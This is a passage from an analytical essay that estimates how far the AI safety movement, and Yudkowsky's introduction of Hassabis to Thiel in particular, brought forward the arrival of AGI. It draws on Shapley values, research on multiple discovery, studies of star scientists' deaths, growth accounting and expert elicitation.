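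The shares also depend on who is counted. The example leaves out Luke Nosek, who argued for the DeepMind investment inside Thiel's firm. If his help was needed too, everyone else's share would change. Treating a movement as one participant or several also affects the result. In the version where all three participants are necessary, the investor and the introducer get 24 months between them. Counting them as a single "movement" leaves only two participants, and the movement gets 18 months.

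A share may also be the answer to the wrong question. If someone asks how much later the company would have started without the introducer, the correct answer is the counterfactual, 6 months, and giving the introducer's share, 2 months, would be a mistake. Shares are useful for dividing praise or blame, and as a warning against adding up everyone's claims.

Shapley values can also mislead someone deciding what to do next. Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that saves three lives, which another donor will fund anyway, or one that saves a single life and has no other donor. If both donors fund the first programme, each gets credit for one and a half lives, which is more than the first donor would get for funding the second. But three people are saved instead of four. A safety researcher deciding whether to join an AI company is in a similar position, and needs to know what the company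 would do without them. The Shapley value also doesn't measure whether the 36 months were good or bad.

### Do the witnesses really agree?

There is still a decent case for believing these people. Founders are the best witnesses to their own motives. Shane Legg credits Yudkowsky's talk, and the stocking experiment is a weak reason to doubt his account. People with opposed aims also agree on the direction of the effect. Altman was glad that the movement had hastened AGI, Habryka was sorry, and Cowen mostly approved, so they can't all have been distorting the truth for the same political reason.

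The witnesses' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the claim is true, and thinks each witness would be twice as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. Three independent witnesses would raise the odds to eight to one, or a probability of 89%. If the other two were only repeating the first, the odds would be two to one, or 67%.

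Cowen was responding to Habryka, so he hardly counts as a separate witness. The Spectator and the other magazines that quote Altman's words about OpenAI add no further evidence. The two remaining sources, Altman and Habryka, probably didn't copy each other, because Habryka wrote his message eight days before Altman's post and Lightcone published it only afterwards. But both had spent years around the same people in the San Francisco Bay Area and may have heard the same stories about how DeepMind met Thiel.

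This hardly matters for the introduction to Thiel, because reporters and biographers have spoken to the people involved. It matters a great deal for OpenAI, where the accounts differ. Yudkowsky blames a conference and Musk's reaction to it, while Altman credits Yudkowsky.

The collection of statements is also skewed toward people who think the safety movement sped up AI. Those who think it made no difference have little reason to write about it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, was unlikely to write that LessWrong had nothing to do with AlexNet. But anyone who thinks the movement did make a difference has an appealing story to tell, in which people who warned of a danger helped bring it about. Altman could use that story to tease a critic, Habryka to explain a regret, and journalists to end a paragraph. The story is just as appealing whether AGI comes ten years sooner or one week sooner, so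 its popularity doesn't show how large the effect was.

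## What methods would give a better estimate?

People usually guess the movement's effect in years directly from a piece of history, without first asking smaller questions, such as how soon somebody else would have acted and how much of AI's progress comes from money. Sociologists, economists and forecasters have methods for such questions. None of these methods can measure the whole speed-up, but most can narrow down one part of it.

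### How soon does a rival turn up?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, writing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that the discoveries needing explanation were those only one person ever made.

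Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that lists of rival discoverers name the people who succeeded but don't show how many others tried and failed. So nobody knows how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely, and if too few do, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable". This warning applies to DeepMind because very few people were trying to start an AGI company in 2010.

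Measuring how common rivals are requires starting from all discoveries, not just the famous ones. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, someone else would get there first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases.

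Clancy then asks what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is 54–67%. But important problems attract more people, which raises the yearly chance. If it is 10%, the chance that nobody succeeds in twenty years is only 12%. Clancy thinks a long wait is most likely for ideas that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand.

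Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers only major inventions, about 190 from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and for 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. The list includes inventions whose importance people recognized only later, so it is weak evidence that even these usually had more than one inventor.

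The time between rival discoveries varies widely. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, and the first two jet engines ran a year apart. Of the more than 250 multiple discoveries that Merton studied with Elinor Barber, about a fifth fell within a year, while about a third were spread over ten years or more. Collections like this leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so they make the typical wait look too short. But most people stop working on a problem once they hear that someone has solved it, which hides rivals who would have made the discovery a little later.

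If a rival has the same chance of appearing each year, the average wait is one divided by that chance. The guess that something like ChatGPT would have appeared 3 to 7 years later without OpenAI therefore implies a yearly chance of 14–33%. That is well above the rate for ordinary research papers, but plausible for a product that Google already had the means to build.

A better estimate would need a list of everyone who tried to start an AGI company or train a very large language model, with when and where each of them got the idea and the money. Independent rivals are hard to find. Potter does not count Thomas Hancock as a second inventor of vulcanized rubber, because Hancock apparently began only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's. By that standard, OpenAI's founding isn't evidence of how soon someone would have replaced DeepMind, since its founders were reacting to DeepMind. Vicarious,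 a Californian company founded in 2010 to build human-like AI, looks like a better case, but its early backers included Thiel's Founders Fund and Dustin Moskovitz.

Rival groups of scientists came closer to working independently during two wars. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85% less, and their research topics drifted further apart every year until the fighting stopped. During the Cold War, an American mathematician was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the country who might be able to help, then found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such questions. Both cases suggest that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time even when capable people are available to find it. AI has no such isolated community, because researchers everywhere read the same papers within days.

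### What happens when a field loses its star?

No one can observe how the 2000s would have gone without Yudkowsky, but economists have used the unexpected deaths of leading researchers to study how much a field depends on one person.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent academics who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators then published 5–8% less, adjusted for quality, and did not recover. So the stars were hard to replace for the people who had worked with them. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* reports that the collaborators' own collaboration networks developed much the same way whether or not the star had died.

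A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happened to the rest of the field after a star scientist died. It started with nearly 13,000 elite life scientists and identified the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. An algorithm sorted papers into small subfields by topic, and the study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive. It measured the change in each group from before the death to after it, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in publishing, cancels out.

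After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5.2%, but the margin of error includes no change. Much of the new work came from people outside the subfield, who drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. These outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, rather than because the stars controlled grants or journals.

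If AI worked the same way, losing one leading figure would hardly change how much work got done, but it would change who did it and which ideas they pursued. Defenders of the movement make a similar argument when they say that careless people would have built AI instead. But these subfields already had dozens of papers each and plenty of salaried scientists, while AGI in 2000 had only a handful of believers, so a missing leader might have taken longer to replace. Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or enormous ones, such as particle physics. AGI research has had both kinds of team at different times. The study also counted papers, so it could miss a breakthrough that was delayed by years if the field kept publishing as much as before.

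When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants it had promised, many of them for work on AI safety. A researcher could compare where people who had received their money before the collapse and people who had not were working a few years later. If those who got the money were more likely to end up building AI models at OpenAI or Anthropic, the grants probably sent some of them there. Foundations that score applicants could similarly compare those who just passed the threshold with those who just missed it, if they were willing to share their records. These studies would measure how grants affected careers in the 2020s, but they wouldn't help with the founding of DeepMind, which happened once and has no control group.

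### How much of the progress could they have moved?

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among workers, machines and better methods. Researchers can divide AI progress the same way among larger budgets, better chips and better software, and then ask which of these factors people motivated by safety could have changed.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the cost of training the leading models grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training computation, close to the 5-fold growth that Epoch AI measures directly.

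Software progress is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho defines it as the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. His best guess is that this falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from day to day. Other estimates also vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that work out to between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year, including 3-fold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking which model reached each level of ability with the least computation.

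These factors multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. A 3.5-fold increase is 1.8 doublings, a 1.49-fold increase is 0.6, and a 10-fold increase is 3.3, so the total is about 5.7 doublings a year. The table shows how each factor's share of that total changes with the estimate for software.

| Yearly gain from software | Share from spending | Share from chips | Share from software |
|---|---|---|---|
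| 2-fold | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 50-fold | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Safety advocates can't have had much influence on chips, at least before the boom, because gamers and ordinary data centres were paying for those. They could have influenced spending, through OpenAI and later Anthropic. Suppose, as an illustration, that training budgets grew 3.5-fold a year for five years but would have grown only 3-fold a year without the advocates. Budgets would end up 2.2 times as large, which is 1.1 extra doublings. At 5.7 doublings a year, that puts AI about ten weeks ahead. The lead would be 17 weeks if software improved only 2-fold a year, because the extra money would then be a larger part of the total, and 7 weeks if software improved 50-fold.

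This calculation assumes that software improves independently of spending, and there is now good evidence that it doesn't. An earlier estimate put the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated the source of that gain by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

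They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended these trends to the amount of computation typical of notable AI models in 2023, which was well below what the largest models used, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data made up 88% of that gain, measured in doublings. Both changes help more as models get larger. Ho finds this persuasive but not conclusive, because the experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the models they are supposed to explain. He thinks better training data also accounts for much of the progress.

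If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company that spends more on training also gets more out of existing ideas. Much of the transformer's advantage, for example, appeared only when somebody paid to make it very large. Part of what the table counts as software would then be due to whoever raised the spending, and the ten weeks in the example would be an underestimate.

Credit for progress is hard to assign when a gain comes from correcting an earlier mistake. OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised developers to increase model size much faster than data. Several of its authors later co-founded Anthropic. DeepMind corrected the balance between model size and data in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this produced a 3.7-fold gain. Anyone who credits DeepMind with that gain should also count the mistake against the safety-minded researchers at OpenAI,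 if companies followed their advice, which is unclear for many models.

Epoch AI's data on chip sales may show the effect of ChatGPT's release. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If 2.5-fold growth would have been normal for 2023 too, the surge brought chip sales forward by almost a year. But this estimate combines the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Separating them would require weekly data on customers' orders between November 2022 and March 2023.

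### Delaying the money in a model

One method is to delay investment in a forecasting model and see how far the date of AGI moves. Bio Anchors is convenient for this because its main assumptions fit in a spreadsheet. Ajeya Cotra, who built it in 2020, assumed roughly that the price of computing halves every two and a half years and that better algorithms halve the amount of computing needed about as often. She also assumed that the budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years until it came to around 1% of American GDP. For simplicity, this example assumes that the budget reaches a limit of $256 billion in 2041 and stays there.

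If the budget stays at $1 billion until 2030, its growth is delayed by five years. In the second column of the table, the budget then grows at the original rate. In the third, companies see that large models are worth the money and double their budgets every year until they catch up.

| AGI arrives without the delay | Later by, at the original rate | Later by, with faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1.9 years | 0.6 years |
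| 2035 | 1.9 years | no time |
| 2041 | 1.9 years | no time |
| Mid-2043 | 1.0 year | no time |
| 2046 or later | no time | no time |

The pass-through formula assumes steady growth, so it would give 1.9 years in every row. In the simulation, however, a late start does not delay AGI if AGI is so hard that budgets reach their limit long before it arrives, or if late starters double their budgets every year and AGI takes until 2035.

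Cotra's growth rates were far too slow. Doubling every two years means growing 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI now measures 3.5-fold. But replacing all three rates with Epoch AI's, including 10-fold for software, only reduces the setback from a five-year delay from 1.9 years to 1.6, if budgets have not reached their limit. Because all three rates rise, the share of progress that comes from spending changes much less than the speed of progress.

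In Tom Davidson's later and more detailed model, investment accelerates once AI can do a certain share of people's work. Late starters therefore speed up automatically, but only because Davidson chose that rule. Karnofsky and his critic disagreed about whether investors respond to what AI can do or to excitement about a product, and no simulation can answer that question. A useful rerun would report results under each assumption.

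### What were they about to do?

Documents and witnesses are the only way to learn what particular people had planned. For DeepMind, the most valuable documents would be Founders Fund's notes from late 2010 and a list of the other investors Hassabis and Legg approached, with their answers. For OpenAI, they would be messages among Altman, Musk and the first researchers, sent between the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and Altman's email that May.

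The best documents record an alternative, such as an offer from a second investor or an application for a university job. A draft plan can be just as useful if it was written before the event that supposedly inspired it. Altman's May 2015 email is one example, since he sent it before Musk and Page's quarrel that July.

Political scientists who trace decisions in this way decide beforehand which document would rule out an explanation and which would nearly prove it. For example, Yudkowsky's introduction made no difference if Hassabis already had an appointment with Thiel through somebody else, but it mattered a great deal if Thiel told a partner that he had agreed to listen only because Yudkowsky vouched for the two men. Writing these tests down before opening the files makes a researcher less likely to see support for a favourite theory in whatever turns up.

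Archives have gaps, though. Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and the case between Musk and OpenAI was about promises and money, so they had little reason to include evidence of who had read LessWrong. Conversations at cocktail parties go unrecorded. An email about starting a company that doesn't mention Yudkowsky is only weak evidence that he had no influence, because people rarely list the authors who shaped their views ten years earlier.

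Interviews can fill some of the gaps if the interviewer asks about alternatives before mentioning Yudkowsky. "Who else were you going to ask for money that autumn?" will produce a more useful answer than "How important was he?" Investors who turned DeepMind down would also be worth interviewing, because they know what would have changed their minds. But the people involved would be recalling events from more than fifteen years ago, and they all know how DeepMind turned out.

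### Asking experts properly

The online guesses about years differ partly because the commenters were answering different questions. Several had also read each other's answers. Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting judgements that avoids both problems. Engineers and governments use it for risks they can't measure directly, such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear plant failures.

The organizer first specifies the counterfactual, because "How much did Yudkowsky speed up AI?" is too vague. A better question is "Suppose Yudkowsky does not introduce Hassabis to Thiel in August 2010, and everything else up to that evening is the same. When does DeepMind, or another company with the same goal, first raise £1 million?" Experts answer privately, so that nobody copies the most confident person. They give a range, usually as low, middle and high values, with a 90% chance that the truth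 lies between the low and the high.

In the version of expert elicitation developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organizer knows and they don't. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten scores well, and of two such experts, the one with the narrower ranges scores better. The organizer then weights everyone's answers to the real question by these scores, and some people get no weight at all. Famous AI researchers and LessWrong veterans would get no extra weight for their reputation or experience. In 2018 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies of this kind and found that most of the experts did badly on the test questions, though a weighted combination usually did well.

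Suitable test questions for this topic would be about how long rivals took to catch up. How many months after GPT-3 did another company announce a model of the same size? How many of Potter's 190 inventions had more than one successful inventor? The answer to the second is 72, which is probably more than most people would guess. Experts would remember some of the answers, so the organizer would need obscure questions.

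The method is weaker here than it is for volcanoes, because forecasts of an eruption can eventually be checked, while nobody will ever learn when DeepMind would have raised its money without the introduction. Experts can prove that they are good at judging how quickly rivals follow a success they have heard about, but that may not make them good at judging how much later the first success would otherwise have come. The panel is also hard to choose, since people who know the history well mostly took part in it, and safety advocates and their critics would probably give different answers. Reporting the two groups separately would at least show how much they still disagree when everyone answers the same question.

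### One introduction, from start to finish

Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel is a small enough event that its effect can be estimated step by step. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them, so the calculation only shows how an estimate could work.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the introduction was decisive, meaning that Thiel would not have invested that winter without it. If it was decisive, suppose DeepMind would have started a year later. The rest of the field would not have stood still during that year, since Google and several universities were also working on neural networks, so suppose that half of the delay carries over into AGI-directed work generally. Finally, take a pass-through of 0.44 to 0.80, the range from the simple model at its illustrative rates. With 52 weeks in a year, the low and high estimates are

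0.3 × 52 × 0.5 × 0.44 = 3.4 weeks

0.3 × 52 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 6.2 weeks

So the introduction would have brought AGI forward by about 3.5 to 6 weeks on average. It changed nothing in seven cases out of ten and brought AGI forward by 11 to 21 weeks in the other three.

The estimate is the product of its inputs, so doubling any input doubles the estimate, and the least certain input matters most. The table starts from a pass-through of 0.6, which gives 4.7 weeks, and changes one input at a time.

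| Input | Starting value | Low and high values | Resulting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the introduction was decisive | 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 7.8 weeks |
| Delay to DeepMind if it was | 1 year | 3 months to 3 years | 1.2 to 14 weeks |
| Share carried into AGI work generally | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 to 9.4 weeks |
| Pass-through | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 2.3 to 7.0 weeks |

The chance that the introduction was decisive has the widest proportional range, a factor of 25. The low end reflects the likelihood that Hassabis would have met Thiel anyway, which also makes 0.3 look high. The length of the delay matters most for the upper end, because without Thiel's money DeepMind might have had to wait until investors were more willing to fund AI. Pass-through matters least, although it requires the most mathematics.

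The speed-up is a little over an hour with every input at its lowest and about 16 months with every input at its highest. Both are very unlikely, since all four inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction. It is fairer to treat each range as a 90% range, with the geometric mean of its low and high values as the middle, and to assume that the four inputs are independent. The middle estimate is then about five days, with a 90% range from about half a day to eight weeks. It is far below 4.7 weeks mainly because the middle value for the chance of being decisive is now 0.1 instead of 0.3.

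The independence assumption is doubtful. If no other investor would have invested in AGI in 2010, the introduction was more likely to be decisive and the delay would also have been longer, so the true range is probably wider. Even if the inputs are independent, the first two account for nearly three quarters of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a scale of doublings), and pass-through accounts for only about a twentieth. Founders Fund's notes from the autumn of 2010 would therefore improve this estimate more than a better model of AI progress would.
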